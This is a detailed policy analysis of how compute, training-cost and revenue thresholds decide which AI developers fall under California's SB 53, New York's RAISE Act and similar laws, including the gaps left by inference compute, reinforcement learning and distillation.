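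In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that developers can typically make up for a roughly 100-fold cut in training compute by using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount of inference compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can make up for a 1,000- to 10,000-fold cut in training compute.

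Replacing some training with extra inference saves the developer money once but adds to the cost of every answer. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, using 100 to 1,000 times the computation raises that to between $1 and $10. This would be too expensive for a free chatbot with millions of users but trivial for someone planning an attack, so cost gives little protection against the incidents these laws address.

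*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a better proxy, a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute. This proxy is hard to apply because a developer knows its training total when training ends, but users choose how long a model reasons on each question. If the developer has published the weights, it can't set a maximum. A legislature could write an assumed inference budget into the formula, but the result would depend heavily on that assumption.

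### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

Developers use reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length, and both the European and the American rules count the compute it uses. But an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more capability than one used for pretraining, so two models with the same total compute can differ widely in capability.

OpenAI's GPT-5 is the clearest example of a model that outperforms an earlier one trained with more compute. According to a September 2025 article in Epoch AI's series on software progress, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling up the later stages of training on a smaller model. Yet GPT-5 scores 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier.

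GPT-5 may even have been below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and GPT-5 used less. If that figure is right, the most capable model on Ho and colleagues' list would not have counted as a frontier model in California. But Epoch labels the estimate low-precision, and when it tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Both models could have exceeded the threshold, and outsiders can't tell without OpenAI's figures.

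This kind of disruption may be temporary. A new training method can bring large gains with little compute at first, and developers then scale it up until it uses a lot. The Epoch article predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to monitor. The machines need to exchange fewer updates than in pretraining, as *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* points out, so a developer can more easily spread the work over several sites.

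### Distillation

Knowledge distillation trains a student model on a teacher model's answers, which are cleaner and better targeted than ordinary web text, so the student needs far less compute to learn the same things. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT was small by current standards, and Pistillo and Villalobos suggest that regulators assume distillation cuts training compute by a factor of up to about ten.

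Distillation saves at least some compute beyond what better algorithms save. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their sixfold estimate. On that estimate, an ability that took 10^26 operations takes 2.8 × 10^24 two years later, and a developer that could also cut compute tenfold through distillation would need only 2.8 × 10^23. Nobody has shown that the two savings multiply in full, but the distilled model would fall below both thresholds even if they didn't.

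Distillation helps a developer copy an existing level of capability with less compute, but unlike better algorithms, it doesn't by itself take the student past the best available teacher. Someone must already have trained that teacher, probably above the threshold, and may have tested it for dangerous abilities, so regulators could have some warning of what students will be able to do. However, the legal duties that apply to the teacher don't extend to the student, and a student can acquire its teacher's skills without its tendency to refuse harmful requests.

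### A threshold for a few models that covers hundreds

All four developments cause under-inclusion. But a fixed threshold also covers more models over time, because developers keep increasing training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year.

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. It estimated that two models exceeded 10^26: xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, at about 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at perhaps 1.5 × 10^26, though Epoch calls the second figure speculative. Some explainers published in 2026 still say that no model exceeds 10^26. That was true of known models when Pistillo and Villalobos said it in December 2024, but Grok-3 exceeded that level two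 months later.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOP of training compute. It extrapolates the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and training time, and assumes that other models' compute will be distributed below the largest much as it has been since 2010. The low and high scenarios vary investment, the number of models released each year and how many of them are close to the largest in compute.

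| By | Median projection | Low and high scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | |
| 2027 | about 30 | 10 to 80 |
| 2028 | 80 | |
| 2030 | 235 | 61 to 528 |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a separate forecast, gives a median estimate of 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, and 165 above 10^25. The projections date from spring 2025 and count models, while the laws place duties on developers, and one company may account for a dozen of the models. Even so, a regulator that expected to read reports on a few models a year would have many more to read by 2030, when Epoch AI expects 10^26 to be an average amount of compute for a notable model.

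Whether this growth makes the law over-inclusive depends on what makes a model dangerous. If a model is dangerous because it can do something society's defenses aren't ready for, then a model well behind the frontier may add little risk, and the threshold should rise. If some abilities are dangerous no matter who else has them, such as expert help with a biological weapon, then hundreds of models above 10^26 may mean hundreds of dangerous models. Better algorithms would make those models more capable than the 10^26 models of 2025, so the law would be right to cover them. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by fixed numbers of deaths and dollars, which fits the second view better, but its instruction to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on the frontier fits the first.

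### The critics and the replies

Machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker published an early critique of compute thresholds, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, in July 2024. Biden's executive order was still in force, and no known model had reached its threshold of 10^26 operations. Hooker called the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026) and argued that this made fixed thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She also objected that many techniques greatly improve a model without adding to its training compute. OpenAI's first reasoning models, released a few months later, supported that objection. According to Epoch AI's survey, early reasoning models improved on some science and mathematics benchmarks by about as much as they would have with roughly ten times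 the training compute.

Caputo argued in early 2025 that regulators might lose the ability to use pretraining compute to decide which developers to watch. Developers were reportedly disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs, and some researchers thought that good training text was running out. One estimate put the world's stock at about 300 trillion tokens, and leading models already used around 15 trillion. If pretraining alone could take models only so far, the leaders would stall at what Caputo calls the pretraining frontier, while chips became easier to get and many other companies caught up. Regulators would then have to watch many developers trying different and less predictable ways to go further.

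Part of this has happened. GPT-5 surpassed its predecessor with less training compute, and Ho observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. But the number of companies at the frontier has been slower to grow. The three models that Epoch AI named at the top of its index in September 2026 came from two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. Caputo had allowed for this, since reasoning also favors companies with a lot of computing power. He also doubted that the AI Act's term "cumulative" training compute would cover the new methods. The Commission's guidelines have since extended it to reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, but not to reasoning at the time of use.

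Legislators can move compute thresholds, as their defenders point out, and European law provides for this, but someone still has to decide how far. To track a fixed level of danger, a threshold must fall as fast as efficiency rises, which means a ninefold cut over two years at the threefold-a-year estimate and a 3,600-fold cut at MIRI's. Lowering the threshold also brings in many weak models, because efficiency varies so much that no single threshold can cover the most efficient dangerous models and leave out the inefficient harmless ones. A threshold that started at 10^26 operations and fell sixfold a year would be below 10^23 within four years, and Epoch AI had already counted at least 324 models above 10^23 by May 2025.

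Better drafting can close some of the gaps. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. SB 53 already goes further by counting all of the developer's own fine-tuning. They would also adjust the total when a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting from scratch, which they estimate saves 20 to 76% of the compute. They would adjust for distillation too, which can reduce the compute needed by up to tenfold. One way to do this is to multiply the student's own total by ten. A student trained with 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP would then count as 2.1 × 10^25 and come under the European presumption, while a phone-sized student at 10^22 would still be far below it. Casper and colleagues would instead count all of the teacher's training, which would cover too many models. The multipliers are rough because, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge,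 they come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings.

Pistillo and Villalobos also argue, as Heim and Koessler do, that compute is only a first filter. This answers the concern about over-inclusion well, because later tests can clear a harmless model. It does much less to address under-inclusion, because a dangerous model below the threshold never gets to those tests. Of the four laws, only the AI Act has a remedy, which is to let the Commission designate such a model.

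## Training cost as a threshold: SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act

California and New York each tried training cost as a second test, alongside compute, before settling on revenue. California's Senate Bill 1047 of 2024 and New York's original RAISE Act of 2025 both combined a threshold of 10^26 operations with a training cost of more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill, and in March 2026 New York replaced its cost tests with the revenue test California had already adopted.

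### California's $100 million floor

SB 1047, archived in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied to "covered models", meaning models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer was to calculate the cost using average market prices for cloud computing at the start of training. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

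Since a model had to meet both tests, the dollar figure could only narrow the law's coverage. As computing got cheaper, a run of 10^26 operations would eventually cost less than $100 million, and only larger runs would then be covered. The dollar figure would therefore exempt developers of future models that cost less than that to train, however capable those models were.

The bill let a state agency set a new compute figure from 2027, but the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* points out that the agency could not change the dollar figures. Those rose only with inflation. The agency could therefore have raised the threshold as far as it liked but lowered it only a little. If $100 million bought 7 × 10^25 operations, for example, cutting the compute figure to 10^25 would have added no model below 7 × 10^25, because every smaller run would have cost less than $100 million. If better algorithms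 had made those smaller models dangerous, the agency could not have extended the bill to cover them.

### Newsom's objection

SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties than SB 53 does. Developers would have had to maintain the ability to shut a model down, undergo an annual independent audit and put reasonable safeguards in place against mass-casualty harms. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such harms.

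In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the debate was about whether to regulate by the cost and number of computations or by a system's actual risks. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also thought the bill was too broad because it would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, regardless of whether the system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

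Newsom was right that thresholds based on size and expense can miss dangerous models, such as specialized biology models, and adding a cost floor can only make this worse. But that is a better argument for adding a law on specialized models than for having no law on large ones. His concern about over-inclusion fits SB 1047's purpose less well, because someone who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need a system deployed by a hospital or a bank. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, replied that if developers may build such systems unsafely, use restrictions can't be enforced on the users, let alone on the systems.

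Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he asked for rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. His message didn't propose a test to replace cost and compute. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and has no test of a model's actual risks. His objection to judging models by size also applies to SB 53, but with less force because that law mainly requires disclosure.

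### New York's cost tests

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on June 12, 2025. Under the text it passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a frontier model was either:

- an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or
- a model made by knowledge distillation from such a model, at a compute cost above $5 million.

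The duties applied only to a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

Summaries of the Act disagree about what the $5 million threshold applies to. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* and the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) attach it to distilled models, as the passed text does. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the original law as covering developers that had spent over $5 million on one frontier model and over $100 million on all of them together. That was the definition in the bill as Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced it in March 2025. That version, which the New York State Senate also publishes, set no cost floor for distilled models. Cooley seems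 to have worked from the earlier text, since it also lists an annual audit and a whistleblower protection section, both of which legislators removed before the bill passed.

The location of the $5 million matters less than the $100 million total, which was in both versions. Any model that met the 10^26 test in the passed Act had cost more than $100 million by itself, so its developer automatically met the total. The total made a difference only to a company that had trained nothing but distilled models. If such a company spent $6 million distilling one model from a competitor's, that model would have been a frontier model, but the company would not have been a large developer. It would have had no duties until it had trained 17 such models, which would have brought its spending above $100 million.

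The distillation clause was therefore narrower than many people assumed. Lapowsky reported in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that the clause was meant to keep companies like China's DeepSeek within New York's rules. But DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly cost less than $6 million, would have added very little to the total, and it would have counted only if its teacher had exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million. A company that trains a model on a competitor's outputs may not know whether the teacher meets those conditions.

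The clause would have done more to cover the leading developers' own smaller models. A company that had trained a $139 million model would have owed the same duties for a $6 million model distilled from it, even though the smaller model was trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

Accredited colleges and universities did not count as large developers to the extent that they were doing academic research. The exemption covered only the research, so a university selling access to its model could not have relied on it. If a developer sold all its rights in a frontier model, the buyer became the large developer and took on the duties.

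### The same run at two prices

The passed Act defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run at average published prices for cloud computing in the United States when training began. An invented example shows how much depends on the price. Suppose a developer trains a model with just over 10^26 operations on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the peak speed of an Nvidia H100:

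10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours

The run costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, which makes the model a frontier model, but $97 million at $1.40, which does not. The model qualifies only if the price is above $1.44 per chip-hour.

At the 2.1-year doubling time that Heim and Koessler cite, the run's cost would fall from $139 million to below $100 million in about a year. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, an ability that cost $139 million to produce would cost about $8 million two years later. A fixed dollar threshold thus stops matching a fixed level of danger even faster than a fixed compute threshold does. SB 1047's adjustment for inflation would have made this slightly worse by raising the dollar figure while computing got cheaper.

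Some of this drift is welcome if the aim is to cover only the largest projects of the day. As compute prices fell, models just above 10^26 operations would gradually drop out of the law's coverage, offsetting the growth in their number. But the rate would depend on the chip market, and models would drop out without anyone having judged them safe.

Developers also pay for computing power in different ways. A company that rents chips pays a cloud provider, perhaps at a discount, while one that owns them pays for the hardware, the building and the electricity, so the actual costs of identical runs could differ widely. Both bills avoided this problem by applying cloud prices to everyone, but they didn't specify which chips or contract lengths to include in the average. The New York bill as introduced used "average market prices", and legislators later inserted the word "published", which at least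 pointed developers to prices that others could look up. A developer near the threshold could still have looked for an average that put its costs below it.

Legislators also narrowed the calculation from compute used "in training a model" to compute used in the "final training run". This excluded discarded runs, and it is unclear whether reinforcement learning after the main run would have counted.

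Officials would have had trouble checking a developer's cost figure because developers rarely disclose what their training runs cost. The RAISE Act as introduced required each large developer to report its total compute cost to the attorney general every year, and it set fines at up to 5% of that amount for a first violation and 15% for later ones. The passed version dropped the reporting duty and capped fines at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A developer that put its run at $97 million would not have had to tell anyone. To challenge that figure, officials would have needed the compute total, the type of chip, and a defensible price.

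Despite these difficulties, a cost test has the advantage of tracking the activity that creates the model. A developer that trains a model for $139 million has spent that money whether or not the model ever earns revenue. Training cost is also a rough indication of who can afford to comply, since a developer that can raise $139 million for computation can probably raise enough for a safety team. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which is thought to be doing large training runs without generating revenue. The cost test could have applied to it as soon as it had trained a model of the required size. Because the $100 million was a running total, a large developer could not have lost that status through a year of poor sales.

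### How revenue replaced cost

New York's governor can wait until the end of the year to act on a bill and can negotiate "chapter amendments" with its sponsors and legislative leaders, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The governor signs the bill, and the legislature then passes the agreed changes. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of the RAISE Act with language taken almost verbatim from SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The replacement text included SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue.

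The sponsors, Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, won back some stricter provisions, mainly on incident reporting and oversight. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that they did not win back the cost test. They also lost the distillation clause. Hochul signed the original text on December 19, after both sides had agreed to replace it. The legislature finished passing the amendment on March 11, 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White, and Hochul signed it on March 27. The original Act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, so the cost tests were nominally in force for about a week.

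Hochul gave two main reasons for the rewrite. In her approval message, quoted in Berman and Oberfield's *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (2025), she objected that the bill would place broad duties on large-scale models "without adequate specificity". In a press release quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025), she described the agreement as a "unified benchmark" with California. Industry lobbyists had also argued that companies needed uniform state laws, and the trade group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the result as a step toward reducing "patchwork policy". Other opponents had wanted no law at all. NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress asked for a veto, and the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, ran advertisements calling the bill bad for start-ups.

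Uniformity benefits companies because they can apply one test in both states. But it doesn't make revenue a better test than training cost, since the two states could just as easily have shared a cost test. California's version prevailed largely because it was already law. The complaint about specificity has some merit, because the definition left developers to choose their own average price, though Hochul doesn't mention the price in the quoted part of her message.

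Gounardes blamed the rewrite on pressure from "Big Tech and VC bullies", according to Fox News' *Dem state lawmakers blame Big Tech pressure*. City & State explained what the sponsors had lost: many AI developers raise millions or billions in venture capital while earning little or nothing, and companies in China generally have lower revenue. One of Lapowsky's unnamed sources said of the missing distillation clause, "They just let China off the hook", which overstates what the clause would have achieved. The sponsors' statement after the signing, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), emphasizes what they had kept. It lists the ways the law goes beyond California's and doesn't mention the change of threshold.

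Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the amendment as narrowing the group of developers with the heavier duties. This is clearly true for developers without revenue, but the amendment also brought in some models that the cost test would not have covered, as these invented cases show.

| Developer and model | First RAISE Act | As amended |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with no revenue; $139 million run above 10^26 operations | All duties | Basic duties |
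| Start-up with no revenue; $97 million run above 10^26, its first | No duties | Basic duties |
| Company with $10 billion in revenue; $97 million run above 10^26, its first | No duties | Basic and heavier duties |
| Company with $10 billion in revenue; $6 million model distilled from its own $139 million model | All duties for both models | Duties for the $139 million model only |
| Start-up with no revenue; one $6 million model distilled from a competitor's frontier model | No duties | No duties |

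The amendment also adds later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the compute total, as SB 53 does, and limits the law to general-purpose foundation models. The first RAISE Act covered any AI model above the thresholds. A model that can only do biology, trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of $139 million, would have been a frontier model under the Act that Hochul signed in December but is not one under the Act she signed in March.

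## The $500 million revenue tier in SB 53 and the laws that followed it

New York and later Illinois took their revenue tests from California's SB 53, so the same test now determines which developers have the heavier duties in all three states. AGORA's archived copy of SB 53 defines a large frontier developer as a frontier developer that "together with its affiliates collectively had annual gross revenues" above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. SB 53 defines "affiliate" but not "control" or "gross revenues", and some cases near the threshold depend on what those two terms mean.

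### Gross revenues

Gross revenue is the money a business takes in from sales before it subtracts any costs. A laboratory with $600 million in sales is therefore above the $500 million threshold even if it loses $3 billion, while one that raised $3 billion from investors and sold nothing is below it, because investment isn't revenue.

The revenue can come from any business, not only from AI. A conglomerate that sells $50 billion of groceries, insurance and furniture a year would become a large frontier developer as soon as it started training its own general-purpose model with a planned 1.5 × 10^26 operations, even if the model never brought in any revenue. Bommasani and colleagues had warned that size thresholds can't separate a company's AI work from the rest of its business.

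SB 53's compute test prevents most such cases, because a company that pays for more than 10^26 operations of its own is doing more than experimenting with AI. A conglomerate that only pays for access to OpenAI's models isn't a frontier developer. One that fine-tunes somebody else's open-weight frontier model probably isn't either, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that the person itself "has used, or intends to use".

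Accounting choices matter only when revenue is close to $500 million. Suppose a group of companies sells $450 million of services to outsiders, and one member of the group also sells $100 million of computing to another. Consolidated accounts would show $450 million because they cancel out sales within the group, while adding up each company's own revenue would give $550 million. The word "collectively" doesn't specify which total to use.

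### Affiliates

An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control, whether directly or through intermediaries. If a company with $40 billion in sales buys 80% of a start-up with 30 employees and $5 million in sales, their combined revenue puts the start-up above the $500 million threshold. Once the start-up begins training a frontier model, it must publish a framework, while an independent start-up of the same size need not.

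Counting affiliates' revenue makes sense if the tier is meant to track resources, since a start-up can use its parent's money and lawyers. It also stops a large company from escaping the heavier duties by moving its laboratory into a subsidiary with no sales. In 2025, for example, xAI combined with the social network X, whose advertising and subscription sales count toward the total regardless of what xAI's own models earn.

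The lack of a definition of control causes more trouble with investors. A majority shareholder surely controls a company, but a cloud provider with a 30% stake, a board seat and an exclusive contract might or might not. An investment fund could also push a start-up above the $500 million threshold through an unrelated business. If the fund owns most of the start-up and most of a furniture chain with $600 million in sales, the two companies are under common control, and the chain's sales count toward the start-up's total.

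It is also unclear whose revenue counts after a sale. If the $40 billion company buys the start-up in June 2027, the start-up will gain affiliates that had far more than $500 million in revenue in 2026, before they were its affiliates. Counting their revenue seems closer to the wording, and it would give the start-up the heavier duties as soon as the sale closed. Counting only the revenue of companies that were affiliates in the previous year would postpone those duties until January 2028.

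### The preceding calendar year

Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a developer knows its status once it closes that year's books. But a developer whose revenue passes $500 million partway through a year does not enter the tier until the next year, which can be a long delay for a company growing as fast as AI laboratories have.

AI companies usually report annualized revenue, which is roughly the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. SB 53 counts what a company actually took in over the year, which is much less when sales are climbing. If annualized revenue starts the year at R and grows smoothly by a factor of g, then:

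revenue for the year = R × (g − 1) ÷ ln g

Take an invented laboratory that has already trained a frontier model. In its first year, annualized revenue rises tenfold, from $100 million to $1 billion:

$100 million × 9 ÷ 2.30 ≈ $391 million

The laboratory ends the first year with annualized revenue of $1 billion, but it still counts as below the $500 million threshold throughout the second year. During that second year, its annualized revenue rises fivefold to $5 billion, and its total revenue is about $2.5 billion. Its sales for the year pass $500 million around the middle of May, but its heavier duties begin only in January of the third year, when its annualized revenue is ten times the threshold.

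The growth in this example is realistic. When Anthropic announced a funding round in September 2025, it said its annualized revenue had risen from about $1 billion at the start of that year to more than $5 billion by August, so it did in eight months what the invented laboratory does in twelve. The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI had taken in $300 million that August, 18 times its monthly revenue at the beginning of 2023. OpenAI's annualized revenue had therefore grown from about $200 million to $3.6 billion in twenty months.

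Neither company benefited from the delay, because both had revenue far above $500 million in 2025, the first year that counted under SB 53. But the delay could allow a laboratory that grows like this in the future to train and release several frontier models before it had to publish a framework.

The same one-year lag applies when revenue falls. A developer with revenue of $600 million in 2026 and $400 million in 2027 has the heavier duties in 2027 and loses them in 2028, even if it still has the same models. The $500 million figure isn't adjusted for inflation, so its real value will slowly fall.

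### Companies over the line

SB 53 doesn't require developers to register, so there is no official list of large frontier developers. The most likely ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. All five clearly pass the revenue test, with X's revenue counted toward xAI's total.

The compute test is harder to check from outside. Among publicly disclosed models up to mid-2025, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 was trained with well over 10^26 operations and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 probably passed 10^26 too. OpenAI, Google and Meta rarely disclose the size of their training runs, but they compete with xAI and Anthropic and can afford runs at least as large. Microsoft and Amazon have ample revenue and train their own models, but they belong in the upper tier only if one of those models has passed 10^26, which outsiders can't confirm.

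Anthropic, one of the companies SB 53 was aimed at, supported the bill. In a letter reproduced in the September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize practices it already followed, and that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar ones.

The committee also listed four examples of modern frontier models: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. At least R1 is not a frontier model under the bill, so the everyday meaning of the term is evidently wider than the legal one. DeepSeek built R1 on DeepSeek-V3, whose training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold.

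### What each tier owes

The two tiers differ in their duties and also in what happens to a developer that ignores them.

| Duty under SB 53 | Who owes it | Fine for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, giving its release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer | Every frontier developer | Large developers only |
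| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and any that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury to a suitable authority within 24 hours | Every frontier developer | Large developers only |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Large developers only |
| Do not silence or punish safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Every frontier developer | None in the penalty section, but the employee can sue |
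| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and publish material changes within 30 days with reasons | Large developers | Yes |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators to each transparency report | Large developers | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Large developers | Yes |
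| Make no materially false or misleading statement about compliance with the framework | Large developers | Yes |
| Give safety staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers | Large developers | None in the penalty section |

Frontier developers in the lower tier have little paperwork. They must publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to others, and a few paragraphs in the technical document they publish with the model anyway would be enough. A small frontier developer that keeps its model in-house therefore has no transparency report to publish. It also has no risk summaries to send, because only large developers report on internal use.

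SB 53's penalty section doesn't allow the state to fine a smaller frontier developer. The section, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* on Public.Law, begins "A large frontier developer that fails" and lists the punishable acts: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow one's own framework. The fine for each violation depends on its severity and can't exceed $1 million. Only the Attorney General can sue for it.

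A start-up with $20 million in sales could violate SB 53 by releasing a frontier model without a transparency report, concealing a critical incident and misleading the public about the danger, yet face no fine under the law's penalty section. The Attorney General might sue under California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 for each unlawful business practice. But this approach appears to be untested for SB 53, and the penalties would be small unless a court counted many violations.

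The legislature's official summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), describes whistleblower protections that bind every frontier developer and let an employee who wins a lawsuit recover attorney's fees. A safety engineer at the start-up could report the concealed incident to the Attorney General and sue if the company retaliated, but the Attorney General still couldn't seek SB 53's penalty for the violation.

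It is unclear whether legislators intended this. In the bill's July 2025 version, only large developers had duties, so a penalty clause that named only them covered every developer with duties. The September amendments added a lower tier of developers with their own duties, but the new penalty clause still named only large developers. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) correctly described the fines as applying to large developers, so senators at least had notice of this limit before their final vote.

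For companies in the upper tier, $1 million is a small sum. It equals 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and about an hour's revenue for one that makes $9 billion a year. The law probably relies more on publicity than on the fine, because a framework is a public promise that journalists, customers and rivals can compare with what the company does.

### From $100 million to $500 million

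SB 53 originally had no revenue test. Under the July 8, 2025 version, anyone who trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" and was subject to every duty in the bill. A legislative finding stated that this threshold captured "only highly resourced developers" spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) considered that version on July 16, and Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, agreed to add a second condition of more than $100 million in annual gross revenue. The committee said it wanted to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. It took the figure from a transparency framework that Anthropic had published nine days earlier. The same amendments removed the finding about highly resourced developers, which would have fit poorly with the new exemption for developers with fewer resources.

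The committee introduced the revenue test in response to Bommasani and colleagues' point that training compute is an imperfect basis for deciding whom to regulate and works best as a first filter. That point concerns how well compute tracks risk, which a revenue condition does not address. The condition limits the covered group to fewer, richer companies that are no more dangerous on average. Their report had also advised against generic thresholds based on company size.

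In early September Wiener amended the bill again. The committee's September analysis lists the changes and attributes them to "opposition concerns". The most important for coverage were these:

- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million and now included affiliates.
- Frontier developers below it, which would have had no duties under the July amendments, received the basic ones.
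- Foundation models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer dropped out of the bill, even when a large developer had made them.
- Annual independent audits, due to start in 2030, disappeared.
- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The analysis contains no explanation of why the new figure was $500 million rather than, say, $250 million. The figure's effect depended on the developer's size, as illustrated by three hypothetical developers that have each trained one model using more than 10^26 operations.

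| Revenue in the previous year | Version of July 8 | After the July amendments | As enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | All duties | No duties | Basic duties |
| $300 million | All duties | All duties | Basic duties |
| $600 million | All duties | All duties | Basic and heavier duties |

Compared with the July amendments, then, the final law is lighter on the middle developer and slightly stricter with the smallest.

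The change in how SB 53 treats smaller models got less attention than the revenue figure but may matter as much. Under the July text, a company that qualified because of one very large model also had to consider its other foundation models and explain in its safety protocol which ones it excluded and why they posed no material catastrophic risk. A small model distilled from the company's largest one would have been covered unless the company could justify excluding it. As enacted, SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer doesn't have to address the distilled model.

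Raising the threshold didn't win over the bill's critics. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wrote that the bill should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They gave DeepSeek as an example of a small company with a powerful model and objected that a developer with revenue below $500 million would be exempt. Their letter overstated the exemption, since such a developer still has the basic duties and is exempt only from the framework and risk assessment requirements.

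The amended text went into print on September 5. The Assembly passed it 45 to 7 a week later, and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The committee noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the new text.

### The same line in New York and Illinois

New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, so a frontier developer's 2026 revenue will determine whether it starts in their upper tiers. A developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2026 will become subject to the heavier duties in California, New York and Illinois on the same day.

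New York sets larger fines for its upper tier. When Governor Hochul signed the original Act in December 2025, her office announced that the agreed changes would let the attorney general sue large frontier developers for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature passed had set maximum fines ten times as high. New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents applies to both tiers.

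In Illinois, the revenue test also determines which developers must hire an independent auditor every year. An audit clause that California abandoned shows what such a duty can involve. Auditors would have judged whether a developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to determine compliance. The developer would have had to give the auditor access to relevant records, and the auditor would have sent a summary to the Attorney General. The clause would have covered developers with more than $100 million in revenue, so the Illinois duty applies to fewer companies.

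Illinois's audit requirement makes the choice of revenue threshold more important. Suppose two developers have each trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and the models are equally capable. One sold $490 million of services last year and the other $510 million. In California, the second must publish a framework and risk summaries, while the first need only publish a short report. In Illinois, the second must also have its work examined by an outside auditor every year, a requirement that doesn't apply to the first. Illinois used the figure California had chosen for a law without audits. It could have set a separate threshold for audits, either higher to spare companies the expense or lower to cover more of the developers that no one else has tested.

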